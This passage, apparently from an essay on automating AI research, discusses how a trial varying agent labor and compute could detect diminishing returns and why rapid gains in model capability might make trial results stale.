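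The agents might also run out of improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, thinks this is broadly true of current agents. In that case, 100 times the labor would bring little progress in the trial, even with ten times the compute. No value of σ in the table predicts this pattern, so comparing the four groups would reveal the problem. A trial that increased only labor could not reveal it, because the small gain would look like a shortage of compute.

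Even a well-run trial may not predict how later agents will behave. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025. If this continued, a trial that took six months from first run to publication would describe agents with a quarter of the newest models' multiplier. Running the same tasks with two generations of models would show whether better agents shift toward ideas that take a lot of compute to test, or only work through the less compute-intensive ones faster.
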